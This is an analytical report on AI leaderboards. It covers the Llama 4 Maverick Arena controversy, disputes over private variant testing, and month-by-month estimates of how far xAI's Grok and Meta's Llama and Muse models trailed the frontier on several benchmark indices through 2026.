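In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, and one of its models, Maverick, debuted in second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the Maverick they had didn't seem better than the models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had given Arena a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". When Arena ranked the released version a few days later, it came 32nd.

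Arena said at the time that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to voters. It later said it had helped Meta test before the release, as it had many other developers. Critics also accused Meta of training on benchmark questions. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the accusations.

In that first week, the ranking showed Meta trailing by almost nothing. In the ranking of 22 November 2026, the released version of Maverick is 260th, eight places below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

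### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. The paper combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" sampled Chatbot Arena battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased Meta models and ten from Google on the main site. Amazon was also among the heaviest users of private testing. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best one. Since every measured rating includes some luck, the highest of many will usually be too high.

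When Singh and colleagues tried this themselves, two identical copies of one Cohere model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them. Their simulated gains are harder to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

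They also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Such data can help a developer tune its models to Arena's users. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

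LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. LMArena said that any developer may test variants privately and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024. It argued that the identical copies' ratings did not really differ, because their confidence intervals overlapped, and pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes. It also said that the size of the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had picked. LMArena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

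Eleven points is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. In the November table, a model with about 3,500 votes has a margin of ±10, or a standard error of about 5 if the interval covers 95%. The luckiest of 50 equally good models would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 points, too high. But variants also differ in how well they suit Arena's voters, and fresh votes don't remove that advantage. Maverick's fall from second to 32nd came from this difference between variants.

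The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public replies had not addressed the central point, that companies could publish only their best result. Arena made one relevant change in September 2025, when it began marking the ratings of models it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release.

Nobody has shown that private testing inflated Muse Wonder's rating. But the top ratings are so close that subtracting 11 points, the effect Arena concedes, would move it from fourth to about tenth.

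### Ranking models by what happens in agent sessions

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks that involve using tools. Besides votes, it records whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt, and how well the model responds to correction. These signals come closer than votes alone to measuring whether the work was useful.

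Arena is still changing the scoring. The first measure of steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena replaced it on 30 September with one that covers every turn. On 12 October it made a similar change to the score for command-line errors, and many models moved. Between the launch and 26 October, Arena added models from Meta and xAI to this ranking but none from Amazon or Microsoft.

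## When did Grok models lead, and how far behind were they otherwise?

Grok models have come first on Arena twice and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index once. They have also led or tied for first on a few narrower tests. None has had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok models have come out roughly three to eight months after a model from a leading lab first scored as high on that index.

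The table below covers every Grok model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The lags are calculated from those data using the first-match and trend-line methods. "Points behind" is the gap between a model's score and the frontier score on the model's release date.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Points behind | Lag by first match | Lag by trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 (December version) | 12 December 2024 | 130.76 | 5.9 | 3.0 months | – |
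| Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 | 139.07 | 5.6 | 3.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Grok-3 mini | 24 June 2025 | 141.04 | 6.5 | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 146.91 | 0.6 | 2.8 months | 1.7 months |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 144.55 | 5.5 | 5.7 months | 6.1 months |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.09 | 4.1 | 3.0 months | 4.7 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 149.16 | 9.4 | 8.3 months | 9.1 months |
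| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.90 | 8.6 | 6.9 months | 7.8 months |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 156.15 | 6.3 | 6.2 months | 7.0 months |

The trend line starts at 137.30 in September 2024, so it gives no date for Grok-2. Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.7 have no scores in the data.

Some new Grok models did not bring xAI closer to the frontier. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, scored below Grok 4, and Grok 4.3 Beta scored below Grok 4.20. Grok-3 mini raised xAI's best score by two points, but the first leading-lab model to match it was OpenAI's o1, which was also the first to match Grok 3, so the running lag did not fall.

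xAI's running lag, measured by first match, averaged about six months between Grok 3's date in the table and the arrival of Grok 4.6. It peaked at ten months in mid-February 2026, just before Grok 4.20. That peak might have been lower if Grok 4.1 had a score.

### Grok 3: first by vote, two months behind by benchmark

xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Arena announced at the launch that an early version, which it had tested under the code name "chocolate", was first overall with 1,402 points. No model had passed 1,400 before. The next model, one of Google's, was less than 20 points behind, so voters would have preferred Grok's answer fewer than 53 times in 100.

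Grok 3 was alone in first place for about two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 tied it for first in early March, and toward the end of that month Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead, about 40 points ahead of both.

Grok 3 was never close to first on the ECI. It scored 139.07, 3.6 points below o1, which OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024. The table's first-match lag of 3.7 months runs to 9 April, around the time xAI opened the model to developers through its API, which lets other software use it. The lag is 2.0 months if measured to the February announcement instead.

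Both dates are defensible, because subscribers could use Grok 3 in February, but most outside testers and companies that wanted to build products on it had to wait seven weeks. During that time Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok 3's gap to the frontier grew from 3.6 points to 5.6, though Grok 3 had not changed.

Grok 3's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 136.44 to 140.28. At the top of that range, o1 is still the first model to match Grok 3, so the lag does not change. At the bottom, the first match is o1-mini, from September 2024, and the lag from the April date becomes 6.9 months. The best estimate is therefore a lag of two to four months, though the true lag could be further above that range than below it.

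### Grok 4: the strongest case for a lead

Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025. xAI charged $30 a month for the regular version and $300 for a package with multiple agents, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The results below are for the regular model.

Artificial Analysis, which had early access, gave Grok 4 a score of 73, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both scored 70. The firm said this was the first time xAI had led the AI frontier. This is the best-supported of the Grok leads, because an independent firm ran the tests itself and used the same method for every model.

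In 2025, however, the index averaged seven tests, mostly of exam questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises. Grok 4 did especially well on the exams, setting records on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The index now mostly measures how well models work through long tasks with tools, which none of the seven tests did.

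OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it took first place on the index. Grok 4's lead had lasted 29 days.

Grok 4 held a longer lead on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model sees a few examples of how one colored grid turns into another and has to work out the rule. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, nearly twice the previous best for a commercial model. A month later, GPT-5 ended Grok's lead on the Artificial Analysis index but scored only 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4 kept its lead there until October, when GPT-5 Pro scored 18.3%.

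The longest lead a Grok model has held on any measure discussed here was three months, on ARC-AGI-2. The test puzzles were held out, so the lead is unlikely to have come from training on the answers. But ARC-AGI-2 tests only one narrow kind of reasoning, and even the leading model failed five out of six puzzles.

The research group METR tests models on software tasks, which are closer to practical work, and measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR put Grok 4's time horizon at about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, the previous leader.

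Grok 4's 20-minute lead over o3 was small on this measure. METR's 95% interval for Grok 4 ran from 48 minutes to almost four hours, and o3's estimate was well inside it. Grok 4 also fell behind the best models when METR required a success rate above 50%, which suggests it could sometimes finish long tasks but was less reliable on shorter ones. Its lead ended when GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes, on the same day as its lead on the Artificial Analysis index.

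Epoch AI reviewed Grok 4's mathematics and found the model good at long calculations and better than before at proofs, though from a low starting point. Grok 4 tended to use brute force even when a neater idea would have solved the problem.

Grok 4 came very close to leading on the ECI, which combines many such tests. It scored 146.91, compared with 147.06 for o3, which came out on 16 April. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are almost identical (145.27 to 148.54 for Grok 4 and 145.34 to 148.51 for o3), so these scores don't show that either model is better.

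Under first matching, the 0.15-point gap between Grok 4 and o3 still counts as a lag of 84 days, or 2.8 months. If Grok 4 had scored 0.2 points higher, it would have passed o3, and its first match would have been o3-pro, released 29 days before it. If it had scored 0.7 points higher, it would have passed o3-pro too and held the record, with no lag at all. Both changes are small compared with Grok 4's interval, which is more than three points wide.

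The trend-line method puts the lag at 1.7 months, because o3 came out about a month earlier than the line predicts for its score. Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as tied, and by that rule Grok 4 was level with the frontier from its release until GPT-5 came out.

Grok 4 is therefore better described as level with the best public models for four weeks than as first or almost three months behind. Whether it led depended on which tests went into the average. GPT-5 then took a clear lead with a score of 150.00, more than three points above Grok 4.

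### One day in November, then a slow winter

After Grok 4, xAI released no model with a higher ECI score for more than seven months. In that time it did return to first place on Arena with Grok 4.1, launched on 17 November 2025. xAI reported that the model's reasoning version scored 1,483 points, 31 more than the best model from any other developer.

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro the next day and reported 1,501 points, ending Grok 4.1's lead after one day. The length of such a lead depends largely on when rivals release their models. If xAI had released Grok 4.1 a week earlier, the same model would have led for eight days.

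A 31-point advantage was large for Arena, although it means winning only about 54 votes in 100. xAI had concentrated on the style, personality and helpfulness of Grok 4.1's answers, which Arena's voters can easily notice. Without an ECI score, there is no good way to tell how much of the gain came from greater ability.

xAI released Grok 4.20 on 17 February 2026, and it scored 152.09. The first model from a leading lab to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, released three months earlier. Grok 4.20 therefore cut xAI's running lag from ten months to three.

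The trend line gives a longer lag of 4.7 months, because no lab had a model that scored between GPT-5 Pro (150.29) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.06). Three months probably underestimates how far behind xAI's research was.

Two months later, xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta, which Epoch AI scored at 149.16, almost three points below Grok 4.20. GPT-5 had reached that level in August 2025, so Grok 4.3 Beta trailed by 8.3 months at release, the longest such lag in the table. xAI's running lag that day was only 4.9 months, because its best model was still Grok 4.20.

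In an article of 30 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Grok 4.3 at 1,500 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, up from 1,179 for a March version of Grok 4.20. On a chess-style scale like Arena's, a 321-point lead means winning about 86% of comparisons. But Grok 4.3 needed about 44% more output to complete the whole index.

The two results can both be right. xAI may have made the model better at professional work while the broader mix of abilities measured by the ECI stayed the same or even got worse. The beta may also have been weaker than the version that Artificial Analysis tested, and the two models' intervals on the ECI overlap slightly.

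Either way, xAI was not near the front that spring. Grok 4.3 ranked 17th on the Artificial Analysis index in May, according to *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

### Grok 4.5 and the return to the top group

xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, its first model since SpaceX listed on the stock market and bought Cursor, which makes AI coding software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, referring to Anthropic's Opus line of large models.

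How accurate that was depends on which version of Opus he meant. Grok 4.5 scored 153.90 on the ECI, above Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025 (149.97) and about a point below Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 (154.98). The current version in July was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 157.73. Sixteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.59.

The Artificial Analysis index supports Musk's description better. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked the model behind only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 came out first of those three, on 23 April, so Grok 4.5's first-match lag was 2.5 months on this index, compared with 6.9 months on the ECI.

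OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the next day, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points, Kimi K3 57 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra 55. These three models pushed Grok 4.5 from fourth place to seventh in just over a week.

Even so, xAI had improved a lot since the spring. Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher on the index than Grok 4.3, and cost $0.31 per task to run, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5. On the ECI, the new model cut xAI's running lag only from 7.6 months to 6.9, because the leaders had improved so quickly since Grok 4.20.

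### Grok 4.6 and the tie on agent work

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, just 35 days after Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). The improvement over Grok 4.5 was five points, not seven, because the older model's score had itself risen from 54 to 56 since July.

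Claude Fable 5, the first model to match Grok 4.6's score on this index, came out on 9 June. Measured from that date, Grok 4.6 was 2.1 months behind at release, compared with the six or seven months estimated from the ECI. SpaceXAI's launch table compared Grok 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 but left out Claude Opus 5, which led the index and had been available for 19 days.

Musk claimed more than the index showed, saying that Grok 4.6 was "objectively" first once intelligence, speed and cost were considered together. The claim is hard to check because no standard formula combines the three. xAI did charge less than Anthropic, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5. But Kimi K3 cost the same per task as Grok 4.6 and scored only slightly lower.

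John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said of SpaceX and Meta, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic" (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026).

A week later, on 20 August, Musk reposted a user's claim that Grok 4.6 had tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, which covers multi-step tasks that use tools. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that both models had 59 points.

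The launch results make the tie plausible. On GDPval-AA, Grok 4.6 was second only to Claude Opus 5. On a test of customer service at a simulated bank, it scored 50.7%, just behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Grok 4.6 needed about 53 steps per task, while Claude Opus 5 needed about 103 but earned a higher rating.

Tests of command-line work make it less certain that Grok 4.6 matched the leaders. Artificial Analysis found it in line with them on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, where it scored 88.4%. On the harder version 3.0, SpaceXAI itself reported 26% for Grok 4.6, compared with 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.1% for Claude Fable 5. A tie on an index is weaker evidence of equal capability when the leaders have nearly mastered the tests in it.

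A repost like this shows when somebody noticed a tie but not when the tie ended. The models it compared were soon out of date. By 9 September, 20 days after Musk's message, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, shared first place on Artificial Analysis's main index.

Musk announced another first place for Grok on 21 August, on a coding test called CursorBench 3.2. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Grok 4.6 had scored 69.9% at its launch nine days earlier, slightly less than Claude Fable 5. The model had not changed since then, and the higher score came from a setting that lets it think for longer.

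This is the weakest of the claimed leads, because the margin is 0.3 percentage points and the benchmark comes from Cursor, which belongs to the same group as xAI and helped train Grok 4.5. The difference in cost is more impressive than the ranking. Grok 4.6 cost $2.81 per task, compared with $17.32 for Claude Fable 5.

### Grok 4.7: better on every listed test, but not first

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". He later set the date at 12 September, then postponed it by some days. The likely reason was a flaw in reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful attempts. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome) reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) that a penalty for long answers was too strong, so the model stopped working on hard tasks too early and did not check its work properly.

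xAI released the model on 21 September, almost six weeks after Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model and longer training on problems that take many hours. The company's table of seven benchmarks shows an improvement over Grok 4.6 on all of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the score almost doubled, from 20.3% to 38.0%.

The same table contradicts Musk's prediction. Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests, one of electrical engineering and one of legal work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Grok on four, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%) and CursorBench 4.0 (51.8% to Grok's 46.3%). xAI had therefore lost first place on Cursor's benchmark a month after claiming it, although on a newer version of the test.

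The choice of comparison models also helped Grok. The table includes GPT-5.6 Sol but omits GPT-6 Astra, which had already tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6 Astra appears only in separate charts. In the GDPval chart, Grok 4.7 has a rating of 1,695, well above GPT-6 Astra's 1,542 but below Claude Fable 5.1's 1,735.

Grok 4.7 came out after Epoch AI had collected its September data, so estimating its lag on the ECI requires an assumption about its score. If it matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which it beat on five of the seven tests, it would have scored 161.06. The first leading-lab model to score at least that much was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, so Grok 4.7 would have been 5.0 months behind at release.

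That assumption is generous, because winning most of the tests in a developer's own table has not been a good guide to how a Grok model scores on a broader scale. Grok 4.6 had also beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight individual tests for which SpaceXAI listed both scores, but it scored 4.9 points lower on the ECI.

xAI's running lag on 5 December 2026 was 7.4 months under the generous assumption, or 10.0 months if Grok 4.7 was no better than Grok 4.6. The actual lag was probably between the two.

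Autumn results from Artificial Analysis also show xAI well behind. On version 5 of its index, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top five places, with up to 58 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. No Grok model led any of the nine tests.

Grok 4.6 scores 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, below the median of 41 for comparable models. Its score fell from 61 because of the change of version, but in August the model had been only two points behind first place.

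### Grok 4.8 and the forecast for Grok 5

Musk said on 14 September that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. He expected it to finish its main training that week and then begin reinforcement learning. On 10 November, eight weeks later, he said it had entered reinforcement learning.

The delay came partly from xAI rewriting its software in C and C++, according to EconoTimes. Musk said that the model's test scores were rising but that he was not impressed by its current state. When asked how it compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good" and called Anthropic's model a masterpiece (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*).

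That admission deserves more weight than most of Musk's comparisons because it went against his interest. But he was describing an unfinished model. A few users of xAI's Grok Bot were due to get access in mid-November, with one or two weeks of polishing to follow.

By 6 December that period had passed without a general release. Neither xAI nor any outside tester had published benchmark results for Grok 4.8, and Grok 4.7 was still the newest text model in xAI's developer notes. Schock traces the rumor of a 9 December launch to a faint "9" in a teaser image and treats it as unconfirmed.

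Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Claude Opus 5.5. International Business Times UK reported in November 2026 that he expected this within two or three months, or between about 10 January and 10 February 2027. Grok 5 has no published scores either.

Even if Musk is right, Grok 5 might not put xAI in the lead. Claude Opus 5.5 was on the Artificial Analysis index by 27 October, so a Grok model that matched it in January would be at least two and a half months behind at release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since then. xAI missed the dates Musk gave for both Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8, so Grok 5 could also come later than he says.

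## How far behind has Meta been?

Meta's position has varied more than xAI's. Measured by first match on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Meta was about one month behind the leading labs in July 2024 and almost 19 months behind on 7 April 2026. The next day it released Muse Spark, and the lag fell to less than five months. In October 2026 a Meta model came within two points of first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Fifteen days later, on a new version of the index, the same model was at least eight points behind.

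The table below lists the main models that raised Meta's best ECI score. The lags are calculated from Epoch AI's September data.

| Model | Release date | ECI score | Points behind | Lag by first match | Lag by trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.56 | 5.1 | 13.2 months | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.97 | 1.0 | 1.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 April 2025 | 133.03 | 11.6 | 6.8 months | 6.0 months |
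| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.56 | 6.0 | 4.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.33 | 8.2 | 6.9 months | 7.4 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.16 | 7.3 | 5.9 months | 7.6 months |

The trend-line lags for the Llama models use Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, and the lags for the Muse models use the steeper line for reasoning models. Llama 3 70B scored below the start of the line for models without reasoning, so it has no trend-line date.

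Between 9 April 2025 and 12 August 2026, Meta's running lag averaged about 11 months. xAI's averaged about six over the same period.

### Llama 3.1 405B: close to the front, but by how much?

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, scored lower than GPT-4, which was already 13 months old. By July, Meta's lag had grown to 16 months. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that anyone could download, cut it to 1.1 months.

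Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, was the first model from a leading lab to score at least as high as Llama 3.1 405B. It scored 130.00, about a point higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 13 May, scored 128.80. If Llama 3.1 405B had scored 0.2 points lower, GPT-4o would have been the first match and the lag would have been 2.3 months.

The uncertainty in the score matters far more than that. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 124.67 to 130.76. At the top of that range, it would have been the best public model, with no lag. At the bottom, GPT-4 would have been the first model to match its score, giving a lag of 16 months.

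The range in months is so wide because the frontier had barely moved. It rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an error of a few points could change the estimated lag by more than a year. Meta was probably within a few points of the best model, which is a safer claim than that it was one month behind.

First matching is a better guide here than the trend-line method, even though it is sensitive to small differences. The trend-line method gives a lag of 5.1 months because the line reaches the model's score around 17 February 2024, but the best public model on that day was still GPT-4, with 126.19 points. GPT-4 was about three points above the line when it came out in March 2023. The leading labs then improved on it so slowly that by early 2024 the line was almost three points above any public model.

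In its notes on the index, Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which could make the gap to closed models look too small. This would affect Meta's Llama models but not the Muse models in the table, which are closed.

Meta soon fell further behind. Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.3 70B, released that autumn and winter, both scored lower than the 405B model. By early April 2025, Meta's running lag was back up to 9.5 months.

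### Llama 4 and a year without a better model

Llama 4 Maverick scored four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B. The leading labs gained far more between the two releases, mostly from reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini had both passed Maverick's level on 12 September 2024, so Maverick was 6.8 months behind.

Maverick's lag in time was about half that of Llama 3 70B, but the model was more than twice as many points behind the frontier. The gap in points was larger because the leaders, who had been improving slowly at the time of Llama 3 70B, had just sped up.

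Maverick did not reason in writing before it answered. Comparing it only with other models that didn't shortens its lag only slightly, to 5.5 months. The first such model from a leading lab to match Maverick was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had also lost its lead among open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, scored 133.12, just above Maverick.

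Critics widely panned Llama 4 as a dud, and Meta later admitted using special unreleased versions for some of its published benchmark results, according to an April article in Fortune (2026). The version that briefly came second on Arena was also different from the one Meta released. According to VentureBeat, the rollout apparently led Mark Zuckerberg to overhaul Meta's AI work in the summer of 2025. He set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI, to lead it.

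Meta then released no stronger model for a year. Its running lag reached 18.8 months on 7 April 2026. By then Maverick was 25.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The February 2026 estimate of 19.5 months is higher, although it was made two months earlier. First matching gives about 17 months for the same date. The higher estimate used a single trend line, which dated Maverick's level to a time before any public model had reached it, as also happened with Grok-2.

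Both numbers describe what Meta offered its users, and neither is a good measure of how far behind its researchers were. Meta's best score jumped by 19.5 points on the day Muse Spark came out, but the company must have made that progress over many months. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as the first product of a lab that was by then nine months old. During those months Meta presumably had a model much better than Maverick, but nobody outside the company could measure it.

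### Higher scores, but no shorter lag

Muse Spark scored 152.56 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached that level on 18 November 2025, so Meta was 4.6 months behind at release. The lag would still be 4.6 months if Muse Spark's score were at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, but only 1.1 months if it were at the top (156.58), a level GPT-5.4 Pro reached first.

The score has also changed since Epoch AI first published it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning* reported it as 154, above GPT-5.2. In the September table, Muse Spark is 0.75 points below GPT-5.2. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so an unchanged model's position can shift.

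Muse Spark looked better on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the three, came out on 5 February, which suggests a lag of about two months.

*Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark led on some health and image benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work. By July, after Artificial Analysis had revised its index, the model's score had dropped to 43, eight points below GPT-5.4. Its weakness in agentic work may explain part of the drop.

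Meta improved the model twice that summer. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.8 points higher on the ECI than the original, and Muse Spark 1.2 added another 0.8. Between April and August, Meta's best score rose by 2.6 points while the frontier rose by 3.9, so Meta's gap grew from 6.0 points to 7.3.

The lag in months did not shrink either. Measured by first match, it rose from 4.6 months to 6.9, then fell to 5.9 in August. That drop depends on Muse Spark 1.2's 0.09-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro. If Muse Spark had scored 0.1 points lower, GPT-5.2 Pro would have been the first match, and the lag would have been 7.8 months. The trend line shows no improvement in August.

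Epoch AI's intervals for the three models overlap so much that even the order of the models is uncertain. Meta could therefore have stayed the same distance behind or fallen back somewhat faster than these lags suggest. There is little evidence that it was catching up on this index.

The quick releases did at least limit the running lag. It rose by almost a year in the year after Llama 4, but between Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.2 it never went above 7.8 months, because Meta released a slightly better model before the lag could grow much further.

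Meta may have been aiming for low cost as well as trying to catch up. When Muse Spark 1.1 came out, Zuckerberg said Meta was focusing on strong agentic and multimodal models "at very low cost", according to a July article in Fortune (2026). A task from the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.26 with Muse Spark 1.1 and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. Meta did not say how its model compared with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Fortune noted that it trailed their flagships on a coding leaderboard.

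### "Meta reaches the frontier"

Meta narrowed the gap on the Artificial Analysis index during the summer and early autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports a score of 51 for that model, effectively level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports 54 for Meta's next model, one point below GPT-5.5. Meta's first-match lag was then 3.4 months.

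Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) carried the headline that Meta had reached the frontier. The version available to developers scored 61, and a higher-effort version available only to partners scored 62. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. The first model from a leading lab to score at least 61 was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, so Muse Spark 1.3 was 2.8 months behind at release.

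Most of the gain came from agentic work. On the simulated-bank test, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 35%, the public version of 1.3 scored 47%, and the preview scored 52%, the highest of any model. The public version cost $0.55 per task, less than any other model with 59 points or more.

Muse Spark 1.3 came out too late for Epoch AI's September table. On a different index, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 at 61 points, but those two models are almost five points apart on the ECI. Muse Spark 1.3's lag at release would be 4.3 months if it matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, or 6.9 months if it matched Grok 4.6. The tie therefore doesn't show whether Meta had gained any ground on the ECI.

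According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Wang said at the time that Meta had more powerful models in development. Meta released two of them less than six weeks later.

### Muse Wonder, second tier by one version and near the top by another

Meta launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

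Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026). Muse Wonder Full was therefore just 20 days behind at release, even though it was ahead of OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also reached 56 before Meta did, as *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported on 28 September.

The lag would have been considerably longer if Muse Wonder Full had scored somewhat lower. A score of 53 would have matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was on the index by 2 September, making the lag at least 40 days. A score of 50 would have matched Claude Fable 5, making the lag 4.1 months.

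Fifteen days after the launch, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models ranked highest, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 50 points. The text of the announcement doesn't include a score for Muse Wonder Full, but the model was outside the top five, so it could not have scored more than 50.

The table shows how far Meta was from first place over these months. The index changed versions during this time, so only the last column can be compared from row to row, and only roughly.

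| Date and version | Meta's model | Its score | Leader's score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 (public) | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 7 September, version 4.3 | Muse Spark 1.3 (preview) | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| 12 October, version 4.3 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| 27 October, version 5 | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | 58 | 8 at least |
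| 9 November, version 5 | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 at least | 14 at least |

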